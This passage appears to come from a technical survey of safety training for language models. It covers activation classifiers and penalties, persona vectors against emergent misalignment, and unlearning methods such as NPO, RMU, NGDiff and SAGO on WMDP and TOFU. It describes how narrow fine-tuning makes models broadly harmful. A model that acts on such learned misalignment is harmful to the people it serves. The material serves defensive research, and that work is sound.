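Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to read the activations and stop the model when it detected harmful content. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot raise the main loss. With the classifier's threshold set so that Llama refused as many WildChat requests as it did after rerouting, harmful requests succeeded 6.8% of the time on average, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The attacks in this test were not designed to fool the classifier, so 6.8% may be an underestimate.

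### Penalising drift during fine-tuning

A penalty on activations can also protect a safe model while someone trains it for a new task. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The task loss is the main loss here. The drift penalty, called LDIFS, adds

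$$\lambda\,\|h-a\|^2,$$

computed on the training data at every fifth layer. They compared it with a KL penalty on the same data, with mixing in 5% of general instruction data, and with a persona vector, which the next subsection explains.

In the table, "broad harm" is the percentage of harmful answers to general questions after training Qwen2.5-7B on bad code, legal, medical or security examples. "Narrow task" is the percentage of bad answers to new questions from the training domain, which measures how well the model learned what the data taught. Both columns average the four datasets. The OpSwap column covers arithmetic with the meanings of the operators changed, averaged over the test's three altered versions. The Faroese column gives results on a question-answering test. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K after reinforcement learning with a smaller model, which scored 66.3 before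 training.

| Training | Broad harm | Narrow task | OpSwap | Faroese | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| Drift penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 | not tested |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| 5% general data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 | 38.3 |

Kaczér and colleagues varied the drift penalty's weight $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1, and neither broad harm nor narrow learning changed much at any value. A penalty strong enough to matter should at least have slowed the narrow learning, so the weight was probably too small throughout. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether activation drift is the right thing to penalise or every fifth layer is the right place to penalise it. The slightly lower Faroese score comes from a single run and could be noise.

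The KL penalty reduced broad harm but also hindered learning from the data, because it compared the model with an earlier version on the same prompts where the task required new answers. On medical data, lowering the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.03 raised narrow learning from 35.8% to 52.5%, but broad harm rose from 1.6% to 10.3%. The main problem here was the penalty's target, since reducing the weight lost much of the protection.

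The complete failure on OpSwap is harder to explain this way. Suppose one token decides the answer, and the original model gives the newly correct token a probability of 0.001. If both losses use the same scale per token and the KL weight is 0.1, their weighted sum is still lowest when that token's probability is above 0.9. The effective weight may have been much larger than 0.1, which would happen if the KL penalty were summed over tokens and the task loss averaged. One pass over the data may also have been too little training.

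Mixing in general data reduced broad harm by 88% without hurting performance on the narrow task, because it constrains the model on other prompts. But it sometimes made answers less coherent. On the security data, the share of incoherent answers to general questions rose from 19% to 26%. Kaczér and colleagues got better results by choosing general examples that misaligned models predict poorly and leaving out refusals. This cut broad harm to 1.0%, again without hurting the narrow task, and 15% of answers on the security data were incoherent.

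### Adding a persona vector during training

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. To build one for "evil", a developer averages a model's activations while it gives evil answers and subtracts the average from when it gives good ones. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer, and removes it before anyone uses the model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model then doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

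Suppose fitting the data requires one unit of the trait, the weights supply $w$ and the vector supplies $\epsilon$, so the loss is $(w+\epsilon-1)^2$. Training ends at $w = 1-\epsilon$. Without the vector, the weights learn the whole trait. With $\epsilon=1$ they learn none of it, and with $\epsilon=2$ they end at −1, which suppresses the trait once the vector is removed. The vector changes the gradient of the main loss, so there is no separate safety loss whose gradient could conflict with it.

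In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found that steering Qwen2.5-7B toward an evil vector during training made gradient descent push away from it. On evil training data, the descent direction had a cosine of 0.012 with the vector, and adding twice the vector changed this to −0.021. Training with the vector added moved the model's activations away from the evil direction, while ordinary training moved them closer. Steering the other way should make the model learn more of the trait. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes such a case, credited to Drake and Eberstadt, in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, though with only one run per condition.

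Grant and colleagues also edited the gradient without adding a vector. Forcing its component along the evil direction to point away from the trait reduced the evil score from 90.0 to 0.5 out of 100. Removing that component, as a gradient projection would, left the score at 89.6, evidently because the model learned the trait through other directions.

The vector can also block things the developer wants the model to learn. In one test by Grant and colleagues, every evil training answer was in capital letters. At a strength of 2, the vector cut the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5, but the share of capitals in the model's answers also fell, from 99.4% to 50.8%. At a strength of 3 or more, it prevented nearly all of the evil behaviour and blocked the capitals too. Before training began, a vector of strength 2 raised the loss on the evil data from 3.70 to 3.97 nats per token. Some of the training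 may therefore have gone into compensating for the vector, which could explain the lost capitals.

In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, reducing the strength helped on some tasks. With medical data, a strength of 5 cut narrow learning from 51.7% to 29.7%, but a strength of 1.5 left it at 49.5% and still removed 93% of the broad harm, so the higher strength caused the loss of learning. With legal data, even a strength of 1 cut narrow learning from 22.7% to 13.7% and left broad harm at 9.5%. The choice of target is the more likely cause there, since bad legal advice may depend on the same direction as general malice. They always added the vector at layer 20, so the effect of the layer is unknown. Narrow learning fell more on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, from an average of 44.4% to 13.1%.

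The vector did the most harm in reinforcement learning. Training without it raised GSM8K accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, but applying it at a strength of 1 removed the whole gain, and a strength of 5 left the model far worse than before training. Supervised fine-tuning uses fixed text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it writes with the vector switched on, so the vector can spoil the training examples. Telling the model in its prompt to be evil, without any vector, gave 91.0%, so the damage probably came from the altered activations rather than the evil theme.

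In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison across nine set-ups in which the data taught one wanted and one unwanted trait. A KL penalty gave the worst balance between the two, even though they computed it on neutral text and picked the best of three weights for each set-up. Persona vectors did better. Their own method replaces the vector with a small LoRA correction that already carries the unwanted trait. The correction is frozen during training and removed afterwards. The basic version suppressed the unwanted trait more than persona vectors did but kept less of the wanted one. A version that learns when to apply the correction kept about as much of the wanted trait as persona vectors and still suppressed the unwanted one more, although the uncertainty across set-ups was large. A random correction of the same size gave no protection, which suggests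 that the benefit depends on the correction carrying the unwanted trait.

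## Erasing knowledge without damaging the rest

Refusal training and representation penalties leave most of a model's knowledge in place. An erasure objective is meant to take the dangerous part out, so that even a successful jailbreak gets nothing useful. Let $L_F$ be the next-token loss on the forget set and $L_R$ the same loss on the retain set. The simplest erasure objective combines them with opposite signs:

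$$L(\theta) = L_R(\theta) - \lambda\, L_F(\theta).$$

This safety loss opposes the main loss more directly than any other, because it is the main loss with its sign reversed, computed on different text. If $g_R$ and $g_F$ are the gradients of the main loss on the text to retain and the text to forget, the safety gradient is $-g_F$, which conflicts with $g_R$ whenever $g_R\cdot g_F$ is positive. A positive value is helpful in ordinary training, where learning from a virology paper also makes the model better at predicting other English prose, because both need the same grammar and much of the same vocabulary. Erasure turns this shared benefit into damage, which is worse the more the two sets of text have in common.

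In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the conflict while removing knowledge of cyberattacks from the Zephyr-7B assistant. The cosine between the erasing gradient and the retain gradient averaged −0.40 over 100 training steps. Yi and colleagues' most negative cosine was −0.16, though cosines from different models and sets of parameters are not strictly comparable.

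### Why gradient ascent never stops

Training on $-L_F$ alone is called gradient ascent because it increases the next-token loss. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$. Ordinary training raises that token's score, and the gradient on the score has size $1-p$, which shrinks towards zero as the model learns. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of this gradient but keeps its size, so it grows towards its maximum of 1 as the model forgets. The loss being minimised, $\ln p$, has no lowest value, so training stops only when it reaches the developer's limit on the number of steps.

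Adding the retain loss does not always help. Suppose a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of the correct token in both the forget text and the retain text. The combined objective is then

$$-\ln p + \lambda \ln p = (\lambda-1)\ln p.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the loss is lowest at $p=1$, where the model has forgotten nothing. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the loss falls without limit as $p$ goes to zero, and the model loses the retain text as well. No value of $\lambda$ gives a result in between. RepBend's penalty had the same fault when it had no floor.

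### Negative preference optimisation

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed a gentler loss, known as NPO. It starts from DPO, treats the forget text as the rejected response and drops the preferred response. With $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the probability that the original model gave the text, *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) writes the loss for one example as

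$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

This can never fall below zero. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}\;\nabla \ln p.$$

Gradient ascent follows $\nabla \ln p$, so NPO moves in the same direction for each example but scales the step by the fraction in front. This fraction is 1 at the start, when $p=p_{\text{ref}}$, and shrinks towards zero as the model forgets. The table shows its effect on a single token with $\beta=1$ and $p_{\text{ref}}=0.5$.

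| Probability $p$ | Push from gradient ascent | NPO factor | Push from NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The floor also fixes the example with one shared parameter. With the same $\beta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$, the retain loss plus $\lambda$ times the NPO loss is lowest at $p = 1/(4\lambda-2)$. This gives $p = 0.5$ when $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.1$ when $\lambda = 3$, so the developer can choose how much to erase by setting $\lambda$.

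For longer texts, $\beta$ matters a great deal because $p$ is the probability of the whole text. Suppose each token in a 100-token text has lost a tenth of its probability. The whole text is then about 38,000 times less likely than before. With $\beta=1$, the factor has dropped to 0.00005 and training on that text has effectively stopped, although the model can still recite it. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is still 0.52. A later variant, SimNPO, avoids the problem by dividing the log-probability by the length of the text. It also drops the reference model.

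A floor limits how strongly the loss changes the model, but it doesn't direct those changes away from shared skills. Xiao and colleagues tested this on WMDP, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Zephyr-7B started with 64.4% on the biology questions and 59.8% on MMLU. Guessing would give 25% on either. Gradient ascent without a retain loss reduced both scores to 24.7%. NPO reduced them to 27.1% and 30.8%, which is hardly better. On the cybersecurity questions, NPO preserved much more of the MMLU score (52.9%, compared with 26.6% for gradient ascent), but it also erased less, with a cybersecurity score of 34.7% compared with 23.4%.

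### RMU and its random target

Nathaniel Li and colleagues published WMDP in 2024 together with an erasure method of their own, RMU. It works on activations at one layer. On hazardous text, it trains the activation $h$ towards a fixed random direction $u$ with a chosen length $c$, by minimising

$$\|h - c\,u\|^2,$$

and on harmless text it keeps activations close to those of the original model. Later layers then receive what amounts to noise whenever the text is hazardous.

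The gradient with respect to $h$ is $2(h-cu)$, which shrinks to zero as the activation reaches its target, so RMU has a natural end point, unlike gradient ascent. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, RMU reduced biology accuracy to 28.0% with MMLU at 50.1%, and cybersecurity accuracy to 27.7% with MMLU at 57.8%. On biology, RMU preserved about 25 more points of MMLU accuracy than gradient ascent but removed about 3 fewer points of biology accuracy.

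RMU works better on some models than on others. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) tried seven values of $c$ from 0 to 10 on a task requiring models to forget 1% of their data. A score for how readily Llama-2-7B reproduced the exact answers fell from 0.80 to between 0.41 and 0.51. For the smaller Phi-1.5, the score stayed at 0.60 at every value of $c$.

### Equal pushes for forgetting and retaining

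A retain loss turns erasure into a problem with two tasks, to which the methods for combining gradients apply. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, point out that the forget set and the retain set differ greatly in size, which makes the two losses hard to balance. Their method, NGDiff, scales both gradients to length 1 and takes the difference:

$$g = \frac{g_R}{\|g_R\|} - \frac{g_F}{\|g_F\|}.$$

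A step against $g$ changes the losses, to first order and per unit of learning rate, by

$$\Delta L_R = -\|g_R\|\,(1-\cos), \qquad \Delta L_F = +\|g_F\|\,(1-\cos),$$

where the cosine is between $g_R$ and $g_F$. Since a cosine never exceeds 1, the retain loss cannot rise and the forget loss cannot fall. Both stand still only if the gradients point in exactly the same direction. For example, let $g_R$ be (1, 0) and $g_F$ be (3, 4). The plain difference with $\lambda=1$ raises the forget loss by 22 but also raises the retain loss by 2. NGDiff moves along a different line, raising the forget loss by 2 and lowering the retain loss by 0.4. This is the same rule as the simplest version of GAPO, with one sign reversed.

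NGDiff also sets its own learning rate. Every ten steps, it measures the retain loss a short distance forward and backward along the update direction, fits a parabola, and chooses the step size that reaches the parabola's lowest point. It leaves out the forget loss because a step meant to maximise that loss would be infinitely long. The extra measurements add less than 7% to the computation.

Bu and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, which contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained each model on the full set, then tried to erase 10% of it. The table gives the percentage overlap between the model's text and the original answers, first for the authors it should forget and then for those it should remember.

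| Method | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Fixed weights, 90% on retaining | 81 / 99 | 81 / 85 | 100 / 100 |
| Fixed weights, 50% on retaining | 3 / 31 | 1 / 32 | 95 / 94 |
| Fixed weights, 10% on retaining | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 41 / 52 |
| NPO | 0 / 0 | 71 / 68 | 39 / 34 |
| NGDiff | 2 / 75 | 0 / 72 | 1 / 100 |

With fixed weights, the two numbers mostly rise and fall together, as in the example with one shared parameter. NGDiff separates them. On Mistral, it erased almost everything it was meant to erase and kept almost everything else, so the damage the other methods did to that model came from how they were set up.

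Part of the advantage comes from the learning rate. With ordinary tuned learning rates, NGDiff kept 61% on Phi-1.5 instead of 75%, still about twice what equal fixed weights kept. Bu and colleagues also tried putting a fixed 70% of the weight on retaining with Phi-1.5. This erased effectively but kept less of the rest than NGDiff did.

Bu and colleagues' proof does not support their claim that any such method whose weights settle will converge to a Pareto-optimal model. They show that the weighted gradient becomes zero, then treat that point as the global minimum of the weighted sum. A zero gradient establishes only that the model is Pareto-stationary. If the forget loss can rise without limit, the weighted sum may have no minimum.

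NGDiff failed badly in two of its tests. On a set of BBC news articles, it reduced Phi-1.5's score on the material to be kept from 37.2% to 0.1%, and Falcon-1B's from 38.6% to 2.5%. Fixed weights that put 90% on retaining left Phi-1.5 at 27.7% and erased slightly more. The first-order guarantee should have prevented this, but Bu and colleagues trained with Adam, whose rescaling can reverse the sign of a change in loss. Scaling gradients to length 1 can also amplify noise. When a model already fits the retain set well, its true retain gradient is close to zero, so the batch estimate being scaled may be mostly sampling error.

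### Putting retention first

Xiao and colleagues argue that erasing and retaining knowledge should not be treated equally, because a developer wants to erase something only if the rest survives. They let the erasing gradient act only where it does not oppose the retain gradient, and they compare two ways of doing this. One applies PCGrad's correction to the erasing gradient alone, separately in each part of the network.

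The other, called SAGO, combines the two gradients entry by entry. It uses the erasing gradient's entry where the two have the same sign and the retain gradient's entry where the signs differ, so no entry of the result opposes the retain gradient. For example, if the retain gradient is (1, 2, −1) and the erasing gradient is (−3, 1, −2), the result is (1, 1, −2).

This gives SAGO an advantage that Xiao and colleagues do not mention. Adam's rescaling cannot change the sign of an entry, so a SAGO step still cannot raise the retain loss to first order, if we ignore Adam's averaging over past steps. A projected gradient step can raise it after the same rescaling.

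The theoretical advantage they claim for SAGO is weaker. They say its step always lies closer to the retain gradient than PCGrad's when both tasks have equal weight, but a retain gradient of (0.5, 1) and a conflicting erasing gradient of (−0.3, 0.1) are a counterexample. PCGrad's step has a cosine of 0.96 with the retain gradient, and SAGO's has 0.61, because SAGO discards the retain gradient's entry wherever the signs agree, which here is the large second entry. In real training, SAGO's step was slightly closer on average, with a cosine of 0.57 against PCGrad's 0.52.

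The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions after erasure, followed by accuracy on MMLU. The retain set was text from Wikipedia.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 / 59.8 | 44.4 / 59.8 |
| Gradient ascent and retain loss | 24.7 / 25.1 | 24.7 / 55.6 |
| With PCGrad | 24.5 / 53.0 | 27.0 / 58.5 |
| With SAGO | 26.0 / 54.1 | 26.2 / 59.7 |
| NPO and retain loss | 30.5 / 38.2 | 31.8 / 46.8 |
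| With PCGrad | 32.9 / 55.4 | 30.8 / 57.5 |
| With SAGO | 30.0 / 56.0 | 29.6 / 58.5 |

On biology, PCGrad erased as much as the plain sum but raised MMLU from 25.1% to 53.0%, so that 28-point loss was avoidable. SAGO combined with NPO was better than the plain sum on both measures in both subjects. On cybersecurity, SAGO with gradient ascent brought the WMDP score almost to the level of guessing and lowered MMLU by only 0.1 points, so nearly the whole alignment tax had come from the set-up.

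Xiao and colleagues conclude that the key is reshaping gradients rather than rebalancing losses. Their experiments do not establish this, because each PCGrad step is also a gradient step on some weighted sum of the losses. If the erasing gradient is five times as long as the retain gradient and the cosine between them is −0.4, PCGrad triples the weight on the retain gradient. The researchers adjusted the weights to match the amount of erasure between methods, but they did not report a full sweep of weights for the plain sum. A heavier retain weight might have achieved many of the same results.

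Two other methods in the comparison also correct conflicts. GRU applies PCGrad's projection to all the parameters at once. With NPO, it reached 26.2% on biology but only 42.1% on MMLU. When both used gradient ascent, projecting separately in each part of the network did somewhat better than projecting globally, with 53.0% on MMLU against 51.0%.

BLUR instead puts forgetting first and pursues retention only as far as forgetting allows. Combined with RMU, it slightly improved both biology scores, to 27.6% and 53.5%. On cybersecurity, it erased 2 points more than RMU alone but also lost 2 points more on MMLU, as one would expect from a method that ranks forgetting higher.

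### Looking one step ahead

All these methods accept the gradients at the current parameters and then combine them. Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, try to move the model to a place where the gradients conflict less. Their method takes a trial step of length $\alpha$ down the retain gradient, computes the erasing loss at the new point and then updates the original parameters. With $L_E$ for the erasing loss and $g_E$ for its gradient, the loss after the trial step is approximately

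$$L_E(\theta-\alpha g_R) \approx L_E(\theta) - \alpha\, g_E\cdot g_R.$$

Lowering this quantity lowers the erasing loss and raises the inner product between the two gradients. However, training then has to take curvature into account, since a change in the parameters affects both gradients.

Patel and Qiu tested the idea on image models. They measured the average gap between each model and one retrained from scratch without the deleted images. When they deleted a tenth of a standard image set, their method had a gap of 0.89 points, and the next best had 1.62. When they deleted half of it, an older method did better, with a gap of 2.18 points against 2.62 for theirs. These tests don't show how the method would do on a language model, where the forget text and the retain text share a grammar.

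### What the spectral result rules out

A theorem from 2026 seems at first to prove that some of the conflict is unavoidable. Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, take the combined gradient of one weight matrix and split it into its singular components. Each component links one input direction $v$ to one output direction $u$, with a strength $\sigma$. Let $F$ be the erasing gradient's effect on input direction $v$, and $R$ the retain gradient's effect on it. Then $\sigma u = F+R$, and a small step along the component lowers the two losses at rates proportional to

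$$F\cdot u = \frac{\|F\|^2+F\cdot R}{\sigma}, \qquad R\cdot u = \frac{\|R\|^2+F\cdot R}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose $F$ is the longer of the two. If $F\cdot R$ is below $-\|R\|^2$, the second rate is negative and the first is still positive, so the step erases knowledge and harms retention. In general this happens when

$$\cos(F,R) < -\frac{\text{length of the shorter}}{\text{length of the longer}}.$$

Bai and colleagues conclude that along such a direction, any sufficiently small update that improves one objective must worsen the other.

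That is correct, but "along such a direction" is a severe restriction. If $F=(2,0)$ and $R=(-1,0.5)$, their cosine is −0.89, which is below the threshold of −0.56, so the condition holds. The component's output direction is (1, 0.5), scaled to length 1. Moving along it lowers the erasing loss at a rate of 1.79 and raises the retain loss at a rate of 0.67. But an update that links the same input direction to the output direction (0.1, 1) lowers both losses, at rates of about 0.2 and 0.4. Every output direction would fail only if $F$ and $R$ were exactly opposed. The theorem shows that some steps are bad, not that good ones are missing, so it cannot establish that erasing must harm retention.

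The condition also explains why equal lengths help. If $F$ and $R$ are equally long, the threshold is −1, and no cosine can be lower. If one is ten times as long as the other, a cosine just below −0.1 is enough to cause damage. NGDiff removes this imbalance for the gradient as a whole, but individual components can still be imbalanced.

Bai and colleagues use the theory to justify dropping the weakest components. When $F$ and $R$ are both large but their sum is small, they must nearly cancel. If $\sigma$ is at most half of $\|F\|+\|R\|$, the cosine between them is at most −0.5. Their method, SSU, therefore keeps only the strongest components, 70% by default, without calculating the two gradients separately.

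The gains on language models were small. Bai and colleagues added SSU to the strongest existing method for erasing TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B without training the model on replacement answers. Utility rose from 0.725 to 0.748 when the model had to forget 1% of the data and from 0.731 to 0.748 for 10%, but fell from 0.752 to 0.728 for 5%. Erasure improved slightly in all three cases. In plain gradient descent, a weak component moves the weights very little, so removing it cannot prevent much damage.

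### Erasing grammar along with facts

Using gradient ascent to make a model forget a text also causes it to lose general knowledge that the text contains, such as rules of grammar. Applied to the sentence "The author was born in Lisbon", gradient ascent makes "was" and "in" less likely as well as "Lisbon". Bu and colleagues suggest that this kind of loss may be an unavoidable part of forgetting a text. But a model can write grammatical English without knowing where an author was born, so the loss does not seem necessary.

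In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to erase only the words that carry the secret. Their method, PALU, uses another language model to mark the sensitive spans in each answer, then treats the words in three ways:

- On the first few tokens of each span, it pushes the scores of the most likely candidates towards one common value, so that the model no longer favours the right one.
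- On ordinary words outside the spans, a KL penalty keeps the model's probabilities close to the original.
- On the rest of each span it applies no loss at all, because a model that has not begun the secret is unlikely to finish it.

The loss on the opening tokens is a squared distance, so like RMU it has an end point.

TOFU makes it possible to measure the avoidable damage from erasure almost directly. Its data is small and describes fictional authors, so researchers can train another copy of the model without the forget set. That copy belongs to the same class of models, so if it has an ability that an erased model lacks, the loss was avoidable. The table shows results for erasing 5% of the data. Forget quality is the result of a statistical test, and values near 1 mean that the test did not distinguish the erased model from the retrained copy. Utility combines several measures of performance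 on everything else.

| Model | Llama-2-7B, forget quality / utility | Llama-3.1-8B, forget quality / utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 0.00 / 0.628 | 0.00 / 0.628 |
| Trained without the forget set | 1.00 / 0.627 | 1.00 / 0.632 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.558 | 0.00 / 0.584 |
| Gradient ascent and retain loss | 0.04 / 0.358 | 0.27 / 0.554 |
| NPO | 0.63 / 0.592 | 0.63 / 0.601 |
| TPO | 0.63 / 0.586 | 0.72 / 0.592 |
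| PALU | 0.71 / 0.624 | 0.92 / 0.616 |

Training without the forget set lowered Llama-2's utility by 0.001 and didn't lower Llama-3.1's, so this task inherently requires almost no loss of utility. NPO left both models with utility more than 0.03 below that of the copies trained without the forget set. PALU closed over 90% of that gap on Llama-2 and about half of it on Llama-3.1, and it also erased more than NPO did.

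Choosing the right tokens cannot fully explain the result, because TPO also concentrates on sensitive tokens and its utility was slightly lower than NPO's. PALU also differs from TPO in its loss and in targeting only the start of each span, and either difference could matter.

It is also unclear how much of a secret PALU removes. If training hides only the first words, a user who supplies them might get the rest. A test of exact memorisation gives some reassurance for Llama-2, where PALU scored 0.59 and the clean copy 0.67. On Llama-3.1, PALU scored 0.65 and the clean copy 0.62, which could mean that a little of the text remained.

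### Harmless uses of the same knowledge

Invented authors are an easy case for erasure because nobody needs to know anything about them. Facts about viruses are harder, since the same fact can help one person make a vaccine and another make a weapon. Refusal training can in principle separate the two uses, because the model may answer in one context and decline in the other, but erasing the fact takes it away from vaccine researchers too.

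For facts like these, the forget set and the main loss have incompatible targets. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 wherever a fact is needed, and erasure reduces this to 0.25. The main loss then rises by $\ln(0.9/0.25)$, or 1.28 nats, on each token that depends on the fact. Any model that has lost the fact to this degree has the same increase. Such tokens are so rare in general text that the average loss would hardly change, but a virologist using the model would encounter them often.

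The WMDP results are consistent with a small loss of this kind. The best version of SAGO in the table still lost 3.8 points on MMLU after erasing dangerous biology. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including virology and several other branches of biology and medicine. If the score on one subject fell from 60% to the level of guessing, the average would drop by only about 0.6 points, so about six subjects would have to fall that far to account for the whole decline. Xiao and colleagues do not give scores by subject, and some of the decline could be further loss from the set-up.

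Damage to closely related knowledge can be much larger. Xiao and colleagues also made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 50 famous people and tested it on related subjects that it was supposed to keep. Overlap with the correct answers on those subjects fell from 85.1% to 44.9% with SimNPO and a retain loss. SAGO raised it to 56.9% but erased slightly less. A large part of the remaining 28-point loss probably comes from the set-up, because the test covers facts about other subjects. Measuring that part would require a copy of the model trained from scratch without data on those 50 people.

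### Removing the data: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Training then needs no forget loss, so no forget gradient opposes the main gradient. The only drawback is that the model doesn't learn whatever useful skill the missing data would have taught.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, aiming to keep general programming ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts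 and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

The filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 remained. One reason may be that the filter came late. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so the filter would not have removed anything about attacks from the original pretraining data. Another reason may be that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. If so, no filter could bring the hacking score back down to 33% without also limiting the model's general programming ability.

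This also limits what the WMDP results can show. Zephyr lost its ability to answer multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, and its MMLU score barely changed. But MMLU hardly tests programming, so it could miss damage to that skill, and a model that fails questions about attacks might still be able to carry one out.

The released version of Kimi scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%, so the filter cannot have ruined Kimi's programming ability. It may still have lowered the score by a few points, but Constantin does not give a score for the version without the cuts.
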